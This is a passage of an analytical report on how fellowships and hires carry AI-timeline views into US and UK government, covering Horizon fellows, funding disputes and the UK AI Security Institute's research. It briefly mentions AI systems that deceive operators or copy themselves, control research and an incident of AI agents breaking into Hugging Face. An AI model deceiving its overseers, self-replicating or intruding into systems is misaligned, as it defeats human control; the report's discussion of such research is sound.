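In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational, according to a guide for office administrators from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021). Senate Rule 41, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires anyone who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year on outside pay to accept the Senate's code of conduct in writing. The supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. The office files these reports with the Senate's Office of Public Records. For a Horizon fellow, the report would name Horizon, which pays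 the salary, but the rule doesn't require it to name Horizon's funders.

The House and Senate both consider whether a fellowship mainly benefits the fellow or the office. Horizon advertises both benefits, promising applicants a career and telling the public that government badly needs their expertise. The more a fellow contributes to an office's AI policy, the harder it is to argue that the fellowship is mainly educational. The fellows who contribute most are also the most likely to bring a forecast's conclusions into a bill.

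### How many fellows there are, and how many stay

Horizon says it has more than 100 fellows and alumni across Congress, agencies and think tanks. TechCongress, which places technologists only in Congress, had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of its alumni had gone on to full-time jobs as congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. Five of the 35 came from the 14-member 2025 cohort.

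That is a retention rate of 27%, against Horizon's 90%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Horizon's figure includes fellows who leave for the Commerce Department or a think tank, and TechCongress's 35 doesn't. Some of the 35 may also have left Congress since. Both organisations publish these numbers partly to attract applicants, and neither figure shows how many alumni work on AI.

Many TechCongress fellows work on AI during the programme. *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress's list of its 2025 placements, mentions AI in eight of the 14 portfolios, often beside subjects like broadband or antitrust. One fellow, Akash Wasil, worked on AI and chip export controls for the majority staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which held the June 2025 hearing where Clark and Beall testified. Another, Rahul Hebbar, covered export controls as a fellow at the House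 Foreign Affairs Committee and continued to cover them after joining its permanent staff. TechCongress placed another 15 fellows in 2026.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, in many fields besides AI. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both cite AAAS and TechCongress as precedents for paying congressional fellows with outside money. The programmes also have some financial ties. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry in a database of nonprofit funding, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. These grants are small, and the larger would cover less than two years of base pay for one Horizon fellow at the 2027 rate.

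The largest grant on the same list, $544,000, went to the Federation of American Scientists. In October 2026 the federation announced a cohort of AI safety fellows chosen from 3,700 applicants, in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). The fellows write detailed policy proposals on subjects like the evaluation of advanced AI models. Because proposals reach officials as documents, this fellowship may influence government more through documents than through personnel, unless its fellows later take government jobs.

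The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe used to lead and which is now called GovAI, has also expanded in Washington. GovAI (2026) reports that it opened a permanent office there and ran three-month fellowships for 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. It plans to grow its US policy research team from five people to dozens. GovAI also teaches a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks, and three cohorts have completed it. A forecast taught on that course would reach participants through the document channel, even though GovAI describes the course as a talent programme.

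Some members of Congress have started to recruit AI staff themselves. In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had asked Clark at the 2025 hearing what America most needed to do, was looking for a fellow to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found no other House member with someone on their personal staff working solely on AI. In other offices, AI is one of several issues a staffer covers, and committee staff have most of the technical knowledge. The majority party hires most committee staff, so an election can replace many of these experts at once.

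Moran introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches at the end of June 2026, before he advertised the post. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in about a month later, so neither the new fellow nor that incident can explain the bill. If the fellow helps write another bill in 2027, Moran's record suggests he would have wanted one even without the fellow.

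### The dispute over Horizon's money

In October 2023, when the Senate was deciding how to regulate AI, Politico reported that three senators leading that work for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first Horizon cohort.

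One charge was that the fellowship selected for a worldview. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship was open to people who shared the foundation's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Zwetsloot replied that Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows hold diverse views on them. The 2022 document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Still, the wording about shared interests probably attracted some applicants and put off others. Horizon had removed that wording from its website by the time Politico looked, so it is better evidence about the first cohort than about later ones.

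Critics also objected to the concerns that fellows might bring to Congress. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would crowd out harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that effective altruists were reaching students early, when views "get locked in place for a long time". This fairly describes how the personnel channel would work. Horizon responds that it takes no policy positions, and Zwetsloot later told the Chronicle that it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Fellows can still shift an office's attention under both rules, because a fellow who thinks extinction is a real possibility will mention it when a senator asks what could go wrong.

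The most serious charge was conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funders have policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit those funders. Raji thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it.

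Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Levine also said Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon said it doesn't steer fellows towards particular offices.

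Whether any of this breaks congressional rules depends on what "benefit" means. If it means money, the link is indirect and uncertain. A fellow's memo would have to influence a licensing law, and that law would have to raise the value of shares whose profits Moskovitz has promised to give away. If "benefit" includes getting the policies a funder wants, which is closer to Stretton's view, the rule would also cover many other fellowships, such as one in which a scientific society's fellow works on research budgets. The House manual's drug company example is about commercial gain, but the manual's ban on "indirect" benefit allows the broader reading.

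David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, complained more narrowly that the public should be able to see where fellows' money comes from. This is harder to dismiss, because the Senate's reports name only the organisation that pays the salary. Public tax filings identify only some of the original donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles the filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Of this, $11.8 million (39%) came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from donors whom the filings don't identify.

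Horizon's most general defence is that host offices direct the fellows' work, and Politico's own reporting partly supports this. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow. But offices take fellows because they lack people who understand AI, as Zwetsloot himself says. A supervisor who knows less about AI than the fellow can more easily check whether a memo suits the senator's politics than whether its forecast is sound.

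In 2025 the Washington Examiner shifted the argument to export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security had researched their effect on AI and biological risks. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. Both fellows received offers to continue in government. That August, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill.

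Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The fellow may have, but the bill can be explained without an AI forecast. National security hawks support chip controls because they want to keep advanced chips from China's military, and a senator can want American firms served first without having a view on when AI will match human abilities. Banks had also written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about Nvidia's dealings with China while the fellow was in his office. The Examiner's evidence shows only that Banks had hosted a fellow. Attributing the GAIN AI Act to a forecast would also require evidence that the fellow worked on the bill, held a view derived from a forecast, and changed something in the bill because of that view.

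Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows who had worked in Republican congressional offices and six who had worked in Democratic ones, which at least makes it hard to call the programme partisan.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a much broader accusation that November. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said effective altruist billionaires had funded with more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and poses unprecedented risks, a view it said leaders of both parties share. Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll provides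 no evidence about fellows and only weak evidence about the cause of public distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors stress.

### What fellows believe about AI timelines

People in this dispute disagree about how much fellows' views vary. Raji told Politico that the network around Open Philanthropy was "so homogenous in their ideology". Zwetsloot says that fellows disagree about AI's dangers, and an anonymous source close to Horizon, who knew fellows socially, told the Washington Examiner the same. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments. These essays are the best of this evidence because anyone can read them, but fellows who publish may not be typical.

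Horizon, TechCongress and GovAI announce where their fellows go and what they work on, but they don't report when fellows expect AI to match human abilities, either before or after placement. Without a survey asking fellows this, we can't infer from the number of placements how many forecast-derived views have entered government.

The number of fellows who expect human-level AI soon could be much larger than the number who bring a forecast-derived view to AI policy. Suppose that 60 of 100 fellows expect human-level AI within ten years. Forty of them concluded this from using AI systems and following the news, and the other 20 hold the view at least partly because of published forecasts. If half of those 20 work on biotechnology or broadband, ten fellows bring a forecast-derived view to AI policy. These figures are invented, and the true number could be two or fifty. Critics and supporters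 who count all 100 fellows overstate the influence of forecasts.

The share of fellows whose views on AI come from forecasts may be falling. When the Federation of American Scientists introduced its 2026 fellows, it listed things that had already happened, including OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and observed that scenarios once hypothetical had begun to look much less so. People who applied that summer could have become worried about AI without reading a forecast, while Horizon's first cohort, who joined before ChatGPT came out, had far less other evidence to go on.

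Views can also change after placement. A fellow who expected human-level AI by 2030 may become more cautious after a year of hearing from colleagues who don't believe it, or more confident after briefings from AI companies. Fellows who think time is short might also leave for an AI company instead of taking a permanent government job, so those who stay would have longer timelines, on average, than the original cohort. A programme could check for both effects by asking fellows when they expect human-level AI at application, after training and a year into the job. Asking the finalists it turned down would also help, since some of them go into government anyway.

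## Who the UK AI Security Institute hired, and what that changed

US fellows usually join an existing office for a year or so, often on a nonprofit's payroll. In 2023 the British government hired AI specialists directly and gave them their own organisation. It started as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its staff test advanced AI models, often before companies release them, and look for ways to make them safer. The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

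Some of the UK AI Security Institute's senior people had warned about AI, or had spent years trying to make it safe, before they joined the government. This makes the institute a good case for studying the personnel channel, though ministers had decided a lot before those people arrived.

### What ministers decided first

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a press release from April 2023, described a taskforce that would help Britain build capability faster in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The aim was mainly to build and adopt AI, though the headline used the phrase "safe AI".

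The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the government named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put "vital AI safety research" first. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promoted London as a home for AI regulation the week before, and Britain was already due to host a summit on AI's risks, according to The Financial Express' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). So ministers had committed the money and shifted the emphasis to safety before Hogarth started.

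Sunak has given his own explanation for the turn. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he traces the institute to a May 2023 Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalls them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. If he remembers correctly, a prime minister already in office heard something close to a forecast from the people building the technology, which fits the document channel better than the personnel channel. However, he was looking back three years at an achievement he is proud of. The meeting also can't explain the £100 million, which his government had announced the month before.

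Hogarth may have influenced ministers before they hired him. His best-known warning about AI, an essay, appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, and the officials who chose him had very likely read it. If so, it reached them as a document while they were in office, shortly before he became their colleague.

### What the senior hires had said before joining

Hogarth had given the plainest warning, arguing in his essay that "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to a summary in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted companies to cooperate instead of racing, to invest more in research on keeping AI under control, and to be open to some government oversight. He had co-founded Songkick, a concert discovery service, and invested in AI start-ups. Tech Monitor noted when he took the job that he had also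 co-written the State of AI report, an annual review of AI progress, since it began in 2018.

The essay may have helped with recruitment too. When he became chair, Hogarth publicly asked AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch. Someone with no connection to the taskforce copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, and remarked that Hogarth seemed to take existential risk from AI seriously. Readers who agreed with the essay had a reason to apply. An essay can change who works for a government even if no minister acts on its argument, though nobody has counted how many of the taskforce's researchers applied for this reason.

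Henry de Zoete came from politics. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he was a special adviser to the education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013 and then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He also founded the company Look After My Bills and sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020. As Sunak's adviser on AI, he led the work on the 2023 summit and setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

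None of those earlier posts required a view on how fast AI would advance or how dangerous it was, so he may well have formed one in Downing Street. But he left in July 2024, became an adviser to an AI governance programme at Oxford, and returned to government in March 2026. Forecasts could therefore have reached policy through him by both channels.

Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she was governance lead, to become the institute's chief technology officer in 2023 (Markson 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Before OpenAI, she had worked with Allan Dafoe at the Centre for the Governance of AI and written an Oxford doctoral thesis on who would govern the technology. Her career illustrates what Dafoe meant by field-building, since the centre helped train someone who later ran a government's technical team. Her thesis subject suggests that she expected AI to matter a great deal,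 but it doesn't show how soon she expected this. She told the *New York Times* in 2026 that the speed of the technology relative to governments kept her up at night. By then she had spent more than two years at the institute, so the remark is poor evidence of what she believed when she joined.

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has given the fullest explanation of why he joined. He had worked on machine learning for ten years and led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he moved to the institute in April 2024. *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons. First, Irving thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. In his view, every existing technical approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could confidently rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He expected good solutions to arrive given enough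 time, and he thought governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices. Second, very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so he thought he could achieve more at the institute than at a lab. The move was also a relief to him, because safety work inside a lab can speed up AI as well as make it safer.

Irving clearly took a government post partly because of what he believed about AI's pace. It is less clear whether that belief came from a forecast, because he names no forecast, date or probability. He compares two speeds, and his own work had prepared him well to judge both.

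Still, calling research too slow assumes a deadline. Safety methods that need another 15 years would be too late for dangerous AI in 2030 but not in 2060. Irving must have had at least a rough idea of the time available. He had very likely read published estimates during his decade in the field, but he could also have got the idea by watching models improve at work. His view is therefore forecast-derived only in a broad sense, and he might have taken the same job even if nobody had ever published an AI forecast.

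### The 2023 complaint about the taskforce

In October 2023, shortly before the summit, the journalism nonprofit The Citizens published an investigation into the taskforce's members, and Byline Times ran a version titled *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The Citizens argued that ministers planned to discuss a "far-off apocalypse" instead of present harms such as bias and disinformation because of the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism. Deborah Raji made a similar complaint about Horizon's fellows that month, but The Citizens also accused the companies of using fear of future AI to distract people from what they were already doing.

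The investigation focused on four people. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. David Krueger, an academic, had received about $2.3 million from funders connected to effective altruism. Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit, had co-founded an investment firm backed by DeepMind's founders. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google over several years.

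The department responsible for the taskforce should have answered Byline Times' questions about how it was handling such conflicts, but it didn't. Munby (2023), its senior civil servant, did promise a House of Lords committee regular checks on one member's business holding, apparently Hogarth's. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the taskforce. This removed his most obvious conflict, though it couldn't change his opinions or friendships. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion.

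The dates count against the claim that these people put extinction on the agenda. Eleven weeks in, Hogarth announced the first members of the advisory board and said he had hired a team of researchers, in a statement reproduced by the University of Birmingham. But Sunak had already promised in June to hold a summit on AI's risks, before Krueger joined as a researcher or Christiano and Bengio joined the board. They could have affected what the summit discussed, but not the decision to hold one. The Citizens could reply that technology companies had already reached Sunak directly, and his own account of the Downing Street meeting supports that.

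The advisory board also had members from outside both networks, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, was a civil servant. Nate Burnikell, who led safety work at the taskforce, had worked on the government's Covid response and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Chris Summerfield, the research director, came from Oxford as well as DeepMind.

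In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced Ilott as interim director. He told Transformer, in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, that nobody knew exactly what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years and that government had to "resist false certainty". A person can say this and still prepare for powerful AI arriving soon, but it doesn't sound like someone who took the job because of a forecast. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted the appointment as a step towards security and away from safety, roughly the opposite of what The Citizens feared.

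The institute's directors came from the civil service, intelligence and politics, while two of its top technical posts went to people from AI labs. Those specialists could still have had influence in a mixed staff, because a director from GCHQ who has to decide which risks deserve a research team will probably ask the chief scientist. Testing The Citizens' concern about which dangers government would study therefore requires looking beyond hiring to what the institute went on to study.

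### How the research changed

In November 2023 ministers set out the institute's remit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and it would test models, carry out research and share information. It would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The document listed four subjects for early tests:

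- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems
- loss of control, including whether a system can deceive its operators, copy itself or help create more powerful systems

The foreword, by the technology secretary Michelle Donelan, quoted a 1965 paper by the mathematician I.J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good thought a machine far cleverer than any person would probably exist before 2000, and he was wrong about the date. The quotation doesn't show that his paper influenced anybody. A speechwriter may just have liked the line, particularly as Good had worked at Bletchley Park, where the summit took place.

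Loss of control was on the list five months before Irving started, so he didn't put it there. By early 2024 the institute had also begun testing models before their release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*. The remit is a less useful baseline for Hogarth because he had chaired the taskforce since June 2023 and may have helped draft it.

Irving's own contribution is easier to identify. While deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if other people already had testing covered. When someone asked what he thought, he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. He later spent most of his time on safety cases, which aren't among the remit's examples of research projects.

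A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. For a weak AI model, the main claim might be that it can't do serious harm. A smaller claim would be that it can't copy itself onto another computer, and the evidence would be tests in which it tried and failed. This argument fails once a model succeeds in such tests. The developer must then argue that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model wouldn't attempt the harm, which is much harder to show. Irving's team set out to map such arguments for increasingly capable models and find the gaps.

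Some of this work can be traced unusually clearly to Irving's earlier research. In 2018, while at OpenAI, he published a proposal with Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems would debate a question in front of a human judge, each pointing out the other's errors. In 2025 Irving and colleagues at the institute published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. An idea he had developed long before he joined the government had become part of a government research programme, which is how the personnel channel should work. But the idea is a technical method that assumes AI will eventually surpass its supervisors, and it does not include a forecast of when.

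The institute now lists its research areas as cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Bias and discrimination are no longer listed. Alignment is the study of whether systems behave as intended, and control is the study of how to constrain them if they don't. Both were parts of the 2023 remit and are now research areas of their own, as one would expect after the institute hired someone with Irving's background.

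When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Their Labour government had inherited the institute from the Conservatives, and they wanted it to concentrate on security. The Citizens might fairly say that they saw this coming. The institute's researchers may have welcomed the change, or even suggested it, but according to the public record, ministers made the decision.

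Because it employs specialists, the government can also measure AI's progress itself. The institute publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report, and its researchers compare the hacking abilities of the leading closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister could infer that restricting access to a dangerous closed model would work for roughly half a year, until something similar is freely available. Because this short-range forecast is based on the government's own tests, officials can check it against the next set of results and rely less on what their advisers read before joining.

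The tests still depend on the companies' goodwill. Sunak's government hired experts who could examine the models, but no government has passed a law requiring companies to give the institute access. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

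### Advice to two prime ministers

In August 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer appointed Leung to replace Clifford as his AI adviser. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her job was to help Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its impacts. Forecasters commonly use that phrase for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though the press office may have used it more loosely.

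Leung's job was at least as much about growth as about danger. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants data centres. Ministers tend to be generous in farewell messages, so he may have overstated her part in all three. Even so, the Ukraine deal and the Growth Zones, like Jack Clark's request to Congress for power stations, have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

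By then, other people from the institute had moved to senior posts. In August 2026 Ilott took charge of the staff of a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, separate from the one Hogarth had chaired, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The same month, Beaumont returned to GCHQ, de Zoete became the institute's director, and Burnikell became its chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

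On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent a letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The two directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Irving had given a very similar reason for joining the institute. The directors may have got the point from him, but many others were making it by late 2026, including the head of Anthropic.

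Burnham told the committee that humans had to remain in control of AI and set out four principles for an international agreement. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). At first sight, a forecast appears to have changed policy within 24 hours.

The order of events makes that unlikely. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter. He told the committee that his intervention had come from conversations with the labs and other leaders as well as from the institute. He also cited a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, saying that organisations had reported more in November than in the previous six months combined. He quoted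 the letter the day after it arrived and asked its writers to publish it, but it probably supported a decision he had largely made.

The institute's advice may have mattered more in the weeks before the letter, when Burnham was working out his position. Without it, he would still have heard from the labs that AI was accelerating, as Sunak had in 2023. But Burnham could have the institute check what the labs told him, while Sunak had no comparable team in government.

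## Studies from other fields of how much personnel change policy

Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung took their views about AI into the British government, but there is only one AI Security Institute, and nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone with different people in charge of it. Courts, legislatures and purchasing offices make thousands of decisions similar to one another every year, so researchers can check whether decisions change when different people make them or when the same people change their beliefs.

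### What people in office can do with a belief

Most government posts, even junior ones, give their holders some way to act on a belief, most commonly by choosing what a superior sees. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) cites the political scientist Richard Hall's observation that even what members of Congress do themselves depends heavily on the facts and choices their staff give them. For example, a staffer who thinks powerful AI is close may offer a senator three ways to regulate it this year and not mention the option of waiting.

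According to *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025), legislative staff also usually write a bill before a member introduces it, do the research behind it and line up support, and their names don't appear on it. A forecast can affect even small choices of wording. For example, someone drafting a bill that covers AI models above a certain size has to decide whether to fix the size in law or let an agency adjust it, and her choice depends partly on how fast she expects models to grow.

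Other officials apply rules that somebody else wrote, but they have discretion where the rules leave a case open. Richard Posner, a federal judge, told the *New York Times* in 2017 that he began by asking what a sensible resolution of a dispute would be, and only then checked whether a precedent stood in the way. Beliefs may also affect whom officials hire. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), which quotes the Posner interview, found that judges who had attended an economics course run by a centre now at George Mason University were more likely than other judges to recruit clerks from that university's law school. They may have admired the school before they took the course, so this is weak evidence that the course changed their hiring. But hiring matters because it can keep a belief in an office after the person who brought it has left.

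A superior can block any of this by asking for other options, rewriting the bill, reversing the decision or turning down the candidate. Montgomery and Nyhan point out that members of Congress hire, promote and fire their own staff. Earlier research they review suggests that members give important tasks mainly to long-serving aides they trust to pursue the member's goals, so a fellow who serves only from January to December may not get those tasks.

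### Economists in government and the problem of selection

In the late twentieth century, many emerging economies lifted their controls on money crossing their borders, a change called capital account liberalisation. Chwieroth (2007), in *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets*, argues that this happened partly because governments appointed economists who had been trained to prioritise liberalisation. To test this, he coded policymakers' professional training and related it to how far their countries liberalised. His argument extends the literature on epistemic communities that Peter Haas began, adding that economists' influence depends on having a coherent team of like-minded colleagues in government.

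Where an economist trained is a reasonable clue to what she believes, though some graduates of free-market departments don't share their department's views. Selection is a bigger problem. A government that already wants to open its capital account has good reason to appoint economists who favour it, since they know how to do it and will defend it in public. Suppose a president privately decides in January to lift capital controls, appoints a free-market finance minister in March and lifts the controls in September. A dataset of appointments and policies would include the appointment and the policy change but not the private decision, so the minister would appear to have caused a policy that she was hired to carry out.

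Checking that the appointment came before the policy doesn't show whether the minister brought the idea or was appointed because the president already wanted the reform, since the appointment would come first in either case. Statistical controls can allow for pressures that researchers can measure, such as a currency crisis, but not for what the president decided in private. If the president already wanted the reform, the minister may still have mattered, because a president can easily fail to get a reform without someone competent in charge. Her contribution would then have been competence, and the idea would have reached the president some other way.

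The equivalent of the January decision is rarely public, but it is for Britain's AI taskforce. Ministers had already turned towards safety when they named Ian Hogarth as chair. A researcher who knew only the dates of his appointment and the AI summit would credit Hogarth with the summit.

The way governments choose appointees can also hide how much influence personnel can have. A government under pressure may appoint a well-known critic to quieten others, and then ignore her. If many governments do this, appointments will seem to have little effect on policy, even though the same people would have changed policy a good deal under leaders who listened to them.

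### Judges who took an economics course

Ash and colleagues dealt with selection much better. From 1976 to 1998 the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran an intensive two-week economics course for serving American judges. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of it, including a beachside hotel where judges could bring their families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended, including appointees of both parties.

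The organisers invited every federal judge to apply and admitted them in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, so some had to wait for a later session. Suppose two judges on the same court both wanted to attend in 1980, but one got a place and the other had to wait a year. For that year, only one of them had been taught any economics. If their rulings diverged in 1981, interest in economics would be a poor explanation, because both judges were interested in it.

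The study extends this comparison to all the judges who attended. It measures how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court in the same year who attended at a different time. The main analysis leaves out judges who never attended, because their rulings were already changing differently. Courts also assign cases to judges roughly at random, so a judge who had just attended should have received a similar mix of cases to their colleagues.

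The data cover about 200,000 decisions by the circuit courts, which hear appeals, and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, which hold trials. After the course, circuit judges were 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, of which early scholars of law and economics had been especially critical. District judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for crimes that didn't involve drugs and 4 points for drug crimes, though the estimate for drug crimes is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The smaller increase for drug crimes fits what the judges were taught, as Friedman wanted drugs legalised.

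The judges' language changed too. Ash and colleagues used software to score how close each written opinion was in meaning to a list of terms like "externality" and "transaction costs". In the first years after the course, the scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. But judges used no more statistical language than before, and perhaps slightly less. They seem to have absorbed the concepts but not the numbers, as the economist in the invented case did with the 2019 report.

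In a smaller set of cases that experts had labelled liberal or conservative by hand, the course had no clear effect on those unrelated to economics. Antitrust law was a priority for the course's founder, Henry Manne, but the antitrust estimates are mostly noise because there were only about 100 usable cases.

One weakness of the finding about regulatory agencies is that, in the main version of the analysis, judges were already becoming more inclined to vote against the agencies in the three years before they attended the course. Perhaps judges who were drifting that way signed up sooner. In some versions of the analysis the drift disappears and the effect of the course remains, but the researchers say they can't fully rule out this explanation. The result also depends on giving each judge equal weight in each year, and it doesn't hold up if courts and years with more cases count for more.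 The comparison is good only for the first few years, because the judges who had to wait soon took the course themselves.

It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from the teaching. The centre often sent judges further reading afterwards and invited them to more events, where they may have made friends who shared its outlook.

The judges already had lifetime posts when they applied to the course, so selection into posts can't explain how their rulings changed. But because they heard the ideas while in office, the course worked like a very long briefing and belongs to the document channel rather than the personnel channel, along with the 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors. The study provides good evidence that a new belief can change the decisions of someone who has the power to decide. The personnel channel also requires people with the belief to get the job, so selection matters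 there.

District judges who had taken the course seem to have been more likely to be promoted to a higher court, at least under Republican presidents. The ideas a judge learned in the course may have helped her reach a more powerful post, but presidents may simply have favored the sort of judge who signs up for such courses.

### Clerks at the Supreme Court

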